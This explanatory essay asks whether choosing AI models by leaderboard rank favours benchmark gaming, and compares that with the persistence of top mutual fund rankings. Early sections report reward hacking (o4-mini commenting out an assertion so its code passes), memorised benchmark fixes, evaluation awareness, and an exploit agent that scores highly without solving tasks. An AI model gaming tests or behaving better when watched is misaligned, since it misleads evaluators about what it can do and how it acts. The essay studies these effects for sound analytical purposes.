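# Does choosing AI models by top leaderboard rank select for gaming?

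## What a top score is made of

People who choose an AI model by leaderboard rank take the one that scores highest on some test, because they expect it to be the most capable. But a model can also score high for other reasons, such as test answers leaking into its training data. Regularly choosing the top scorer may favour those other causes too, and a little algebra shows when it will.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by their scores. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming, holds 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, then edits the code to try to fix the bug. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. The model solves the task if its code passes all of them, and its score is the percentage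 of tasks it solves.

Buyers use leaderboards to choose among released models. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that engineers use them to pick models to deploy, companies quote the numbers in press releases, and investors use them to justify valuations. Fund investors do the same when they move money into whichever funds did best recently, a habit called *return-chasing*.

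Developers also select among versions of a model before release, mostly out of public view. While a model trains, its developer saves copies of it, called *checkpoints*. The developer may also train several variants on different data, test them all and release one. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied that model in 2025, describes early "snapshots" that went through small pilot deployments and late ones that outside organisations tested. Only the version they choose appears on the public leaderboard. Judging the whole field by what remains after the failures drop out is called *survivorship bias*.

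### What counts as gaming

*Gaming* means raising a score in ways that do not reflect the ability or conduct the test is meant to measure. *Skill* is that ability itself, which should show again on a fresh test of the same kind. Gaming in this sense does not require bad intent. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built. NIST's *Background* to that work adds that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better.

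Training on the test questions is the clearest case. SWE-bench Verified is drawn from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company probed could reproduce the original human-written fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out one fix after seeing a snippet of the bug report, and Gemini 3 Flash did something similar given only a task's ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen in training.

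In *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, the model itself satisfies the scoring rule without doing the intended task. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes a bug in which overlapping data kept causing an assertion to fail. An assertion is a line of code that halts the program if a condition isn't met. The bug report suggested removing the overlap, but OpenAI's o4-mini instead commented out the assertion, and its code passed.

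*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it then behaves differently. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a simulated user repeatedly stated a strong opinion and then switched to the opposite one. After the third switch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me". Anthropic found refusals or remarks of this kind in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. Recognition becomes gaming only when the model behaves better than it would elsewhere and its score rises as a result.

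### Splitting the score

Write a model's score as

S = T + G + e

where T is skill, G is the gain from gaming and e is noise, all in points of score. Noise covers the luck of which questions came up and of how a particular run went. Picking the top score favours lucky errors, so that score tends to overstate the winner's true level. This is the *winner's curse*, and it gets worse the more candidates there are to pick from.

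Now take a model that scores d points above the average of all candidates. How much of d is gaming? Suppose the terms are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. Then the best estimate of one term, given the total, lies on a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of that term with the total (how far the two rise and fall together), divided by the variance of the total. Since the total contains G,

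Cov(G, S) = Var(G) + Cov(G, T) + Cov(G, e)

and the last part is zero if noise is independent of the rest. Hence

expected extra gaming = d × [Var(G) + Cov(G, T)] / Var(S)

with Var(S) = Var(T) + Var(G) + 2 Cov(G, T) + Var(e). Expected extra skill has the same form, with Var(T) in place of Var(G), and expected extra noise is d × Var(e) / Var(S). The three add up to d.

*Enrichment* means that gaming is more common, or larger, among the selected models than among all candidates. Under the formula, it occurs whenever Var(G) + Cov(G, T) is positive, which requires gaming to vary between models. If every model gained the same ten points from leaked answers, Var(G) would be zero. Every score would be ten points too high, but the top models would have gamed no more than the bottom ones.

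Suppose skill, gaming and noise vary independently, with standard deviations (typical distances from the average) of 10, 4 and 2 points. Their variances are 100, 16 and 4, which sum to 120. On average, a model that scores 20 points above the mean gets 20 × 16/120, or about 2.7, of those points from extra gaming. Choosing that model therefore selects for some gaming, but mostly for skill.

| The field | Lead | Skill | Gaming | Noise |
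|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill varies widely, gaming independent of it | 20 | 16.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Skill varies widely, correlation −0.5 with gaming | 20 | 20 | −1 | 1 |
| Near-equal leaders, gaming independent of skill | 5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Near-equal leaders, correlation −0.5 | 5 | 0 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

In the second row, more skilled models tend to game less. The covariance is −20, which outweighs the 16 of Var(G), so the leader has one point less gaming than the average model. With these spreads, the leader games less than average once the correlation between skill and gaming drops below −0.4. In general, the threshold is minus the spread of gaming divided by the spread of skill. The top of a leaderboard is therefore not always enriched for gaming. If weak models gamed because they couldn't do the work, and strong models just did the work, the scores with the least gaming would be at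 the top.

The lower rows reduce the spread of skill to 2 points and keep everything else the same, as might happen among leaders who can all do nearly everything on the test. Gaming now accounts for two-thirds of a five-point lead. No correlation between skill and gaming can reverse this, because gaming now varies more than skill and the correlation would have to be below −1. The correlation of −0.5 that helped when skill varied widely makes things worse here, because none of the expected lead then comes from skill.

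The top models on a benchmark often have nearly equal scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the top models' scores are so close that the test barely separates them. SWE-bench Verified was saturated by early 2026, when the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that an older model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a competent programmer would fail, but a model that remembered the original fix would pass. The flawed problems come to about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If skill alone can't solve them, a model that hasn't memorized the fixes can score at most about 84%, so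 memory can separate the leaders' scores far more than skill can.

The obvious check is a *held-out test*, one that nobody used or saw while building or selecting the candidates. Skill carries over to the new test, while noise is drawn afresh. The tendency of high-ranked models to rank high again is called *persistence*. Whether gaming carries over depends on the kind, because memorised answers lose their value on new questions but a knack for fooling graders may still work on the next grader. The 20-point leader in the table's first row should keep about 16.7 points of lead if gaming stops helping and about 19.3 if it helps as much as before. A small drop on a retest therefore doesn't prove that the lead was free of gaming.

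### Rare, large exploits

The bell curve is an optimistic assumption because it treats gaming as something every model does a little more or a little less of, whereas a real loophole can earn most of the marks for the few models that use it. Buntz describes an "exploit agent", a program that Berkeley researchers built to attack benchmarks. It scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth without solving a single task.

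Suppose 10,000 models vary in skill with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 1% of them, regardless of skill, have an exploit that adds 60 points to their scores. Assume the scores have no noise. About 225 of the 9,900 models without the exploit score more than 20 points above that group's average. Practically all of the 100 models with the exploit also pass that bar, and they make up 31% of the models above it. If the bar is raised to 40 points, the expected counts are 0.3 models without the exploit and 98 with it.

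| Score above the honest average | Exploiters among those who pass | Average skill of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| more than 10 | 6% | 14.3 |
| more than 20 | 31% | 16.4 |
| more than 30 | 88% | 3.9 |
| more than 40 | 99.7% | 0.7 |

Stricter selection at first picks more skilled models, but at the highest bar the chosen models are barely more skilled than a random draw. That group leads the field by 60 points, nearly all of which come from gaming. Given the exploit's variance of about 36, the formula for normally distributed terms would attribute only 16 of those points to gaming.

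Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They mostly study a training method that rewards a model for answers human raters would like, but they also cover plain selection, which keeps everything whose true value plus error exceeds a threshold. They assume that value and error are independent. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, meaning roughly that its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, and value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises without limit, the expected value of what passes falls back to the average without selection. If the error's tail is light enough, as with a bell curve or any error that has a maximum, the expected value rises without limit, provided value has no ceiling.

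*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post from which the paper grew, gives the clearest explanation. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the cases at least four standard deviations above average reach five. Extremes are so rare that a very high total usually comes from a fair amount of value plus a fair amount of error. Under heavy tails, the further out a case already is, the more likely it is to reach the next step, and a very high total almost always comes from either value or error alone.

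The 60-point exploit isn't technically heavy-tailed, because it has a maximum. If the bar rises to 80, everyone who passes is an exploiter with at least 20 points of skill, so selection again favors skill, as the second theorem implies. But benchmark scores stop at 100%, and within the range where they fall, a rare large exploit distorts selection as a heavy tail would. Kwa and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they count a bounded error as effectively heavy-tailed if it is large enough and has the right shape.

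How often this happens in practice is much less clear. The same paper examined two reward models, which are programs trained to score text as human raters would, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case on random text. That is mildly reassuring about reward models. A benchmark's grader is often a short script with a hole in it, and I see no reason —

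## What happened to top-ranked mutual funds

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy stocks or bonds. In an *active* fund, a manager picks what to buy, while an *index* fund holds whatever is in a market index such as the S&P 500. Investors have chosen active funds by past rank for decades, and because funds publish their returns, researchers can check how the top-ranked ones did afterwards.

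A fund manager's return in one year reflects both skill and luck, much as a benchmark score does. The following year is a held-out test because nobody could see it when the ranking came out. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard* gives the usual reasoning: "Genuine skill is more likely to persist, while luck is random and fleeting." If top ranks come from skill, top funds should rank high again more often than they would by chance.

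### One scorecard, several answers

The American edition of that scorecard covers the funds with the longest records. In the *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* for year-end 2025, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues rank funds by return within categories such as large-cap (funds that buy shares in large companies), then split each category into halves and quartiles. They leave out index funds and funds that stick to one sector, and they use a University of Chicago database that keeps the records of funds that later closed. Their employer licenses indices to the index funds that compete with active managers, so it has an interest in the result. The scorecard also includes the underlying counts, which are more mixed than its summary.

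| Large-cap funds | Later result | Share that did it | Luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half in 2021 | Top half in every year through 2025 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| Top quartile in 2023 | Top quartile in both 2024 and 2025 | 29% | 6.25% |
| Top quartile over 2020–22 | Top quartile over 2023–25 | 6.25% | about 22% |
| Bottom quartile over 2020–22 | Top quartile over 2023–25 | 49% | about 22% |
| Top quartile over 2016–20 | Top quartile over 2021–25 | 14% | about 16% |

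The headline result, in the first row, is that 15 of the 334 large-cap funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there for the next four years. If each fund had a 50% chance of staying each year, about 21 would be expected to remain, or 6.25%. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that outperformance is mostly luck. But a shortfall of six funds is well within what chance produces, and every other category of stock fund came in above 6.25%, with small-cap funds at 9.8%. They also stress that none of 2021's 164 top-quartile large-cap funds stayed in the top quartile through 2025, but chance alone would have left an average of only 0.6 funds.

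The yearly counts look less like chance than the total does. In 2022, 196 of the 334 funds stayed in the top half, somewhat more than coin tosses would give. In 2023, 173 of those 196 dropped out. Of the remaining 23, 17 stayed in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Independent coin tosses would not concentrate so many failures in 2023. More likely, many large-cap funds hold similar stocks, so they fall in the ranking together when different stocks start to outperform.

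The three-year periods show the same pattern. Of the 160 funds in the top quartile over 2020–22, only 10 were in the top quartile over 2023–25. That is also 6.25%, but luck alone would give far more here, because a fund has to succeed only once. The simple benchmark is 25%. Because some funds closed, merged or changed style, only 22% of all the large-cap funds finished in the top quartile, so 22% is the fairer benchmark. Meanwhile, 79 of the 160 worst funds rose to the top quartile. Independent luck would have produced similar success rates in both groups, so the ranking did carry information about later performance, but in the wrong direction.

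In the second row, 50 of 173 funds stayed in the top quartile, whereas about 11 would have done so by chance. One year earlier, the share that stayed was 0%.

Whether top-ranked funds seem to stay on top depends heavily on the period studied. When one kind of stock keeps winning, the funds that hold it look persistently good, but if the period includes a turn in the market, they look like failures. Neither result isolates skill. The number of funds also overstates the evidence, because 160 funds with overlapping holdings amount to far fewer than 160 independent tests. Morningstar, a fund research company, studied nearly 9,000 funds and also found that persistence varied with the period. In the calm markets of 2016 to 2019, often more than 30% of top-quartile active funds stayed in the top quartile for a second year, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In 2020, when markets were turbulent,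 only about 15% did.

Fund closures complicate comparisons over longer periods. Ganti and colleagues say that if performance is random, half of the winners in one five-year period should win again in the next. Only 39.6% of large-cap winners did, but a quarter of the original winners had closed, merged or changed style by then. Among the rest, 53% won again. High-yield bond funds did better still relative to chance. Of the 38 in the top quartile over 2016–20, 18 were there again over 2021–25.

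An active fund can also rank well inside the top half of its peers and still trail the S&P 500. In 2025, 79% of active large-cap funds returned less than the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices' mid-2026 *SPIVA U.S.* scorecard puts the share at 67% for the first half of that year.

### Luck that lasts a year

*On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) breaks down the returns of 1,892 American stock funds between 1962 and 1993 to find out what contributed to top rankings. The sample includes the roughly one-third of funds that had closed by the end of that period. Each January, Carhart sorted the funds into ten equal groups by the previous year's return, followed the groups for a year, and sorted again.

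In the ranking year, the best group beat the worst by 24 percentage points. The next year it led by about 8 points, roughly a third of the original gap. If Carhart had adjusted only for how strongly each group moves with the market, the top group would have beaten expectations by 2.6 points a year, which would look like skill.

He also compared each group with a mix of four passive strategies. One holds the whole market. The others favor small companies over large ones, cheap stocks over expensive ones, and last year's winning stocks over last year's losers. The last strategy exploits *momentum*, the tendency of stocks that did well over the past year to keep doing well for about another year.

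Company size, cheapness and momentum accounted for 4.6 points of the 8-point gap between the best and worst groups of funds, with momentum the largest part. Differences in fees accounted for 0.7 points and trading costs for 1. Nearly all of the rest came from the worst group, since Carhart could explain all but 0.1 points of the 5.4-point gap between the best group and the second-worst.

Carhart also tested whether managers showed skill by spotting and using momentum. After he adjusted for the four strategies, funds that behaved as if they followed a momentum strategy earned no better returns than funds that did the opposite. He concludes that most winners held last year's best stocks by chance and then kept them. More than 80% of the top group changed each year, compared with the 90% expected by chance, and most of the differences between groups disappeared after one year.

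This weakens the rule that luck doesn't last. In the score formula, S = T + G + e, the noise e is drawn again on every retest. Here some luck carried over into the next year, so a simple persistence test would have counted it as skill.

The worst funds were the exception. Their expenses averaged 1.92% a year, against 1.22% in the top group, but they underperformed by about twice as much as their fees and estimated trading costs could explain. A bottom ranking therefore predicted future performance better than a top ranking did. More recently, Morningstar also found that more than half of bottom-quartile active funds either stayed at the bottom or shut down over five years.

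In *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, Choi and Zhao (2021) repeated Carhart's test and extended it to data he had not used. The persistence disappeared in the new data, even though the original finding had three decades of data and a sensible explanation behind it.

### A simulated industry without skill

Another weakness of persistence tests is that they can miss real skill, because a single year's ranking is so noisy that the top group may contain few of the best managers. Suppose true skill varies between funds with a standard deviation of 1.25 points a year, and luck with an illustrative standard deviation of 5 points. If both are normally distributed, a fund that finishes 10 points above average can expect to keep only about 0.6 of a point of that lead the next year (10 × 1.56/26.56).

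Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, therefore used each fund's whole record. They estimated the *alpha* of 3,156 funds from January 1984 to September 2006, meaning each fund's average return beyond that of a comparable passive portfolio. They then subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns. The adjusted returns varied from month to month just as the real ones did, but every fund's true alpha was zero.

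They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the sample, allowing repeats, and estimated all the alphas again. Some funds now looked very good and others very bad, purely by luck. They did this 10,000 times and compared the average spread of the simulated results with the real spread. The table shows t-statistics (alpha divided by its standard error) because a short or volatile record can produce a large alpha by chance.

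| Position among funds | Luck alone | Real funds, after fees | Real funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, a real fund at the 95th percentile did slightly worse than a fund at the same percentile in a simulation where only luck separated the funds. Real funds caught up and took a small lead only around the 99th percentile, and that lead disappeared when Fama and French also adjusted for momentum. But this is a fairly demanding comparison, because every simulated manager has just enough skill to cover the fund's costs.

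Before fees, fund returns had more extreme highs and lows than luck alone would produce, so some managers added value and others destroyed it. Fama and French estimate that true alpha before fees has a standard deviation of about 1.25 points a year. On that estimate, roughly 16% of managers beat a passive portfolio by more than 1.25 points a year before fees, and 2.3% by more than 2.5. Their figures imply that fees took about 1.3 points a year from the average fund. A manager one standard deviation above average would therefore roughly cover the fees, leaving investors with about the same return as an index fund.

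### When the losers vanish

Both of these studies were designed to keep dead funds in the data. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) had shown in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that if poor performers disappear from the records and some funds take more risk than others, past performance can appear to predict future performance even when it doesn't.

In a hypothetical group of 200 funds, none has any skill. A hundred are low-risk and finish each year either 1 point above or 1 point below average, with equal odds. The other hundred are high-risk and finish either 10 points above or 10 points below. Any fund that finishes 10 points below average closes at the end of that year.

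In the first year, 50 of the risky funds win and 50 close. In the second year, 25 of those winners win again and 25 close. The 50 first-year winners average zero in the second year, as expected without skill. But a database that lists only the funds still open after two years contains the 100 calm funds and 25 risky ones. Those 25 led the ranking in both years. Anyone who studied only that list would find perfect persistence at the top and overstate the average fund's performance by 2 points a year.

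Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, reran a simulation by Brown and colleagues with the same settings, which came from estimates for real stock portfolios. They gave 600 funds no skill and removed the worst 10% each year, which left 393 after four years. Sorting the survivors into two groups produced false persistence. But when they sorted them into eight groups, the very worst survivors did better the following year than the groups just above them. A fund that survives a terrible year is probably high-risk, and high-risk funds that survive tend to have good results in other years.

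In the earlier data on real funds, which Hendricks and colleagues were defending, the worst group mostly stayed worst and results improved steadily with rank, instead of following that J-shape. They argue from this that short-run persistence was real. That is compatible with Carhart, who also found short-run persistence and attributed most of it to momentum and costs.

In practice, leaving out funds that have closed can hide persistence in performance. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) found in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* that 3.6% of funds disappeared in an average year between 1962 and 1995, and that these had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. Leaving them out inflated average annual returns by 0.07 points in one-year samples and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years, but it weakened the evidence for persistence. This is probably because funds tend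 to close after several bad years rather than one, so the remaining data include funds that did badly and then recovered but omit many that kept doing badly.

So the direction of the bias depends on the rule that determines which poorly performing funds disappear. The bias still matters for current funds. Ganti and colleagues report that 23% of bottom-quartile American stock funds closed or merged over the following five years, compared with 10% of top-quartile ones.

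### The case for skill

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006) used simulations like Fama and French's but found more skill. In *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, they studied American stock funds from 1975 to 2002 and found that a sizable minority of managers picked stocks well enough to more than cover their costs, and that these managers' superior results persisted.

The two teams used similar data and the same general technique, so their disagreement puzzled people for years. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried both methods on simulated data in which they knew which funds were skilled, and found faults in both. Kosowski and colleagues resampled each fund separately, which discards the tendency of funds to rise and fall together, and their test found skill too often when there was none. Fama and French kept that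 tendency by drawing the same months for every fund, but they included funds with as few as eight months of returns. Some young funds then had very few observations in a simulation and produced extreme t-statistics. This exaggerated the effect of luck, so the test could miss real skill. Using corrected versions of Fama and French's method, Harvey and Liu got results somewhere between those of the two teams.

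Another objection is that investors' returns may be a poor measure of managers' skill. In Berk and Green's 2004 model, managers differ in skill, but a fund's money becomes harder to invest well as the fund grows. Investors move money to managers whose past returns suggest skill, until the funds are so large that investors expect no further advantage from them.

A small example shows how this removes persistence. Suppose one manager can beat the market by 3 percentage points and another by 5, before any costs. Each charges a fee of 1 point, and each billion dollars in a fund lowers its return by another point. Investors add money to the first fund until it holds $2 billion, when its expected advantage over the market is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The second fund grows to $4 billion, when its advantage is 5 − 4 − 1 = 0. From then on, neither fund is expected to beat the market after fees, and which one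 ranks higher depends only on luck, even though one manager is much better than the other.

Skill would show up instead in the size of the fund. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Berk and van Binsbergen therefore multiply a fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the amount of money it manages. In the example, the first manager earns 1% on $2 billion, or $20 million a year, and the second earns $40 million. They found that the average real fund added about $3.2 million a year by this measure, and that large differences between managers lasted for as long as ten years. If that is right, a lack of persistence in returns is weak evidence about whether managers have skill, because it may only mean that investors have already found the skill and paid for it.

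Fama and French don't accept the 2004 model as a description of the industry. It implies that funds match the market after costs, but they found that active funds as a whole fell short by 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on which passive strategies they allowed for. They also object that the model has active investors as a group beating the market before costs. That is impossible if passive investors earn the market's return, because active investors together must then earn it too, before costs.

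These objections weaken the model's exact prediction more than its mechanism. Fama and French measured the shortfall of the industry as a whole without simulations, so Harvey and Liu's criticism doesn't apply to it, and investors have evidently put more into active funds than the model predicts. Money could still flow to good managers and remove part of their advantage. But the model can't easily explain the reversal after 2022. Inflows should bring a strong fund back to the average, but the top funds of 2020–22 then did much worse than average. The model also doesn't explain why Carhart's worst funds kept enough investors to go on losing money for them.

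On balance, some managers probably do have skill, and a recent ranking is a poor way to find them.

### Funds and models

The fund data are not evidence that top-ranked AI models will fall back too, because the main reasons funds fall back don't apply to models.

A fund changes constantly as its manager trades or leaves and as it takes in more money, but a released model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) stay the same unless the developer replaces them. A developer can offer a new version under an old name, so a buyer has to check which version earned the score. If the version is the same, a second test measures the same system as the first.

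In Berk and Green's model of mutual funds, a good manager's edge shrinks because too much money arrives to invest. Popularity doesn't reduce an AI model's ability in this way. A model that can fix a software bug can still fix it after a million more people start using it, even if the service gets slower. Active investors can also beat the market only at other investors' expense, whereas two AI models can both fix the same bug.

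AI models are also far easier to retest than fund managers. A manager whose style did badly in 2023 couldn't run that year again. An evaluator can run a model on the same benchmark a hundred times to average out the luck of individual runs, then write new questions to see whether the skill carries over. If the model's score drops on a comparable new test, the cause can't be inflows or a change in the market. It could still be luck in the first test or gaming that worked only on the old questions.

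Skill may also vary more among AI models than among fund managers. Market competition leaves most managers close in skill, while a leaderboard can include both a frontier model and one that fails nearly every task. Model rankings therefore resemble fund rankings mainly where the top models are nearly equal.

Model leaderboards are open to the same statistical errors as fund rankings. The winner's curse applies to any noisy ranking, and survivorship bias can arise wherever developers drop weak versions before release or a leaderboard removes models. Carhart's winners are the most useful warning, because their lead persisted for a reason other than skill. A model that is generally good at fooling graders could likewise stay on top across benchmarks. Carhart could distinguish momentum from skill because he measured momentum separately from returns. The equivalent check for a model is to read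 through its attempts to see how it earned its points.

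## Investors who buy past winners, and funds that court them

A high rank is worth money to a fund company even when it predicts little about future returns. Investors put a disproportionate share of new money into the funds that recently did best, and that money raises the company's income because it charges a percentage of the assets it manages.

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, measured how investors responded to past returns in 690 American stock funds between 1971 and 1990. They ranked each fund by its past year's return against funds with the same objective, then calculated how much new money arrived over the following year as a share of the fund's assets. Within the top fifth, a rise of five percentiles went with 8.4% more new money. Elsewhere, the same rise went with between nothing and 1.4%, and in the bottom fifth performance made practically no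 difference. Raw rank still predicted inflows after they controlled for returns adjusted for market exposure. The response was strongest among funds with high fees, which they take as a sign of heavy marketing.

Rewards of this shape make gambling attractive to fund companies. By Sirri and Tufano's estimates, a fund at the 80th percentile that climbs ten percentiles attracts extra money worth about 16% of its assets, while one that slips ten percentiles forgoes about 2%. A fund with an even chance of either would attract extra money worth about 7% of its assets on average, although the gamble does nothing for its investors. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated the relationship between performance and inflows for growth and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992, and concluded that it gives managers a reason to change how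 much risk they take.

### What the buyers get

Professional investors also chase past returns. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal (2008) followed 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations that run pension plans, between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors hired investment firms after large excess returns (returns above a benchmark), but these excess returns did not continue after the hiring. According to NAPA, an American association of retirement plan advisers, the newly hired firms had excess returns of 11.55% over the three years before a switch, compared with 2.03% for the fired firms. Over the next three years, the fired firms outperformed the hired ones by 1.03 percentage points. Goyal and Wahal conclude that sponsors who switched would have done about as well by keeping their existing firms.

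In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) found a worse outcome in later data. The firms with which sponsors placed $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017 went on to do significantly worse than others the sponsors could have chosen. If past returns had been pure luck, the chosen firms should only have fallen back to the average. But sponsors were not choosing on returns alone. The published version reports that personal connections affected hiring about as much as past performance did, without bringing higher returns.

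The most widely quoted estimate for fund investors as a whole comes from Morningstar's *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026). The average dollar in American funds earned an estimated 8.7% a year over the decade to the end of 2025, while the funds themselves returned 9.9%. A fund's published return assumes that someone invests a lump sum at the start and leaves it there, whereas Ptak's figure gives more weight to the periods when investors had more money in the funds. The 1.2-point gap therefore comes from when people bought and sold. In American stock funds, the gap was only 0.4 points.

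Investors can earn less than the fund they hold without having lost anything by chasing winners. Suppose an investor puts $100 into a fund that gains 20% in its first year. Impressed, she adds another $100, and the fund gains 5% in the second year. The fund's average return is about 12.2% a year, but she ends up with $231, a return of 10% a year on her dollars. The gap of 2.2 points arises because her second $100 missed the first year's gain. If every other fund also earned 5% in the second year, she lost nothing by choosing this one.

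*Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns* (Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from the cost of buying before poor returns. Using the sample from Morningstar's previous edition, which also reported a gap of 1.2 points, it estimates that poor timing cost investors 0.10 points a year. Riley, who worked on that study, notes in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* (2026) that if returns were purely random, people who chase winners would show a sizeable gap but be no poorer for it. Ptak concedes much of this, warning that investing part of every paycheck can also open a gap and that nobody should read the gap as a literal cost.

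The smaller estimate fits the fund data better. If top ranks reflected only luck, buying top-ranked funds would do little harm beyond fees and trading costs. Funds that raise their rank in ways that hurt later returns are a greater risk to buyers.

### More risk late in the year

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, treated the calendar year as a tournament. A fund that is behind at midyear has little to lose, so its manager may take more risk to try to finish near the top. They compared the volatility of returns in the two parts of the year for 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Midyear losers increased their risk more than midyear winners did, and the effect grew stronger over time, as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

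Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. He traced the earlier result to correlation between one day's return and the next, which biases risk estimates based on only a few monthly returns.

Looking at what funds held avoids that problem. Chevalier and Ellison compared portfolios in September and December of the same year and found that funds changed their risk in the way the flow of money would reward. The behaviour may have faded since. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that low performers took more risk towards the end of each year until 2000, but not afterwards. It also reports that managers shifted risk less when new money was less concentrated on the winners. Ma, in *Flow-Performance Relationship and Tournament Behavior in the Mutual Fund Industry*, also found that whether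 funds that are behind at midyear take more risk depends heavily on how steeply the rewards rise near the top.

*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports a U-shaped pattern in which managers with very good earlier results, as well as those with very bad ones, took more risk than those in the middle. It attributes this mainly to managers' fear of losing their jobs, so some of the risk-taking had little to do with courting investors.

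Simple arithmetic suggests that gamblers should be overrepresented among the top funds. Suppose 1,000 funds have no skill. The returns of 900 have a standard deviation of 5 points, and those of the other 100, the gamblers, have a standard deviation of 10. About 20 of the 900 will finish more than 10 points above average, along with about 16 of the gamblers, so gamblers make up 44% of that group but only 10% of all funds. If the gamblers start 5 points behind, as midyear losers might, about 7 of them still finish that high and make up a quarter of the group. Gamblers are also overrepresented at the bottom. The tournament studies give fair evidence that this form of gaming existed in some periods. It plausibly put more gamblers at the top, but the studies measured changes in risk and did not test for this.

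### Buying just before the close

A fund calculates its share price from the closing prices of the stocks it holds. A manager who buys more of those stocks in the last minutes of trading in December can raise their closing prices and therefore the fund's return for the year. Anyone who buys into the fund that day pays too much, and the next year's return suffers when the prices fall back in January. Regulators consider this practice, known as *portfolio pumping*, illegal.

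In *Leaning for the Tape*, Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002) checked the daily returns of 2,829 stock funds between 1985 and 1997 for signs that funds had inflated them. On average, 80% of the funds beat the S&P 500 on the last trading day of the year, and 37% did the next day. At the ends of the other quarters, the figures were 62% on the last trading day and 40% the day after. They found little sign of inflation at month-ends that did not also end a quarter.

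They considered two reasons for managers to do this. The first was to finish just ahead of the S&P 500, which would put unusually many funds slightly above it. But over 14 years, 86 funds finished 0.1 points below the index, 81 tied with it and 74 finished 0.1 points above, so there was no bunching. The second was to move into the part of the ranking where each extra place brings in the most money. The year's best funds did show the most inflation, as this explanation predicts.

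| Funds, ranked by return up to the day before | Last day of the year | First day of the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | +1.11 | −0.64 |
| All other funds | +0.62 | −0.35 |

The figures are average returns relative to the S&P 500, in percentage points. Carhart and colleagues ranked the funds before the final day, so the inflated prices cannot have put a fund in the top 5%. The other funds' gains don't necessarily mean that all of them were inflating prices, since many would have held the same stocks.

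Trading records support the same conclusion. In the smallest fifth of stocks, prices rose by more than a percentage point in the last half-hour of the year. Year-end prices were also more inflated in stocks held by the best-performing funds than in others of similar size and recent return. Carhart and colleagues had no records of which manager placed which order, so the evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of another explanation for why the inflation occurred in the last half-hour, at quarter-ends, and more in the top funds' stocks.

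The top funds did pump more than the others, but the effect was small. They gained about half a percentage point more than the others on the last day, whereas the best tenth of funds in Carhart's 1997 study beat the worst tenth by 24 points in the ranking year. Pumping could change the order of leading funds with nearly equal returns, but on average it was far too weak to turn an ordinary fund into a leader.

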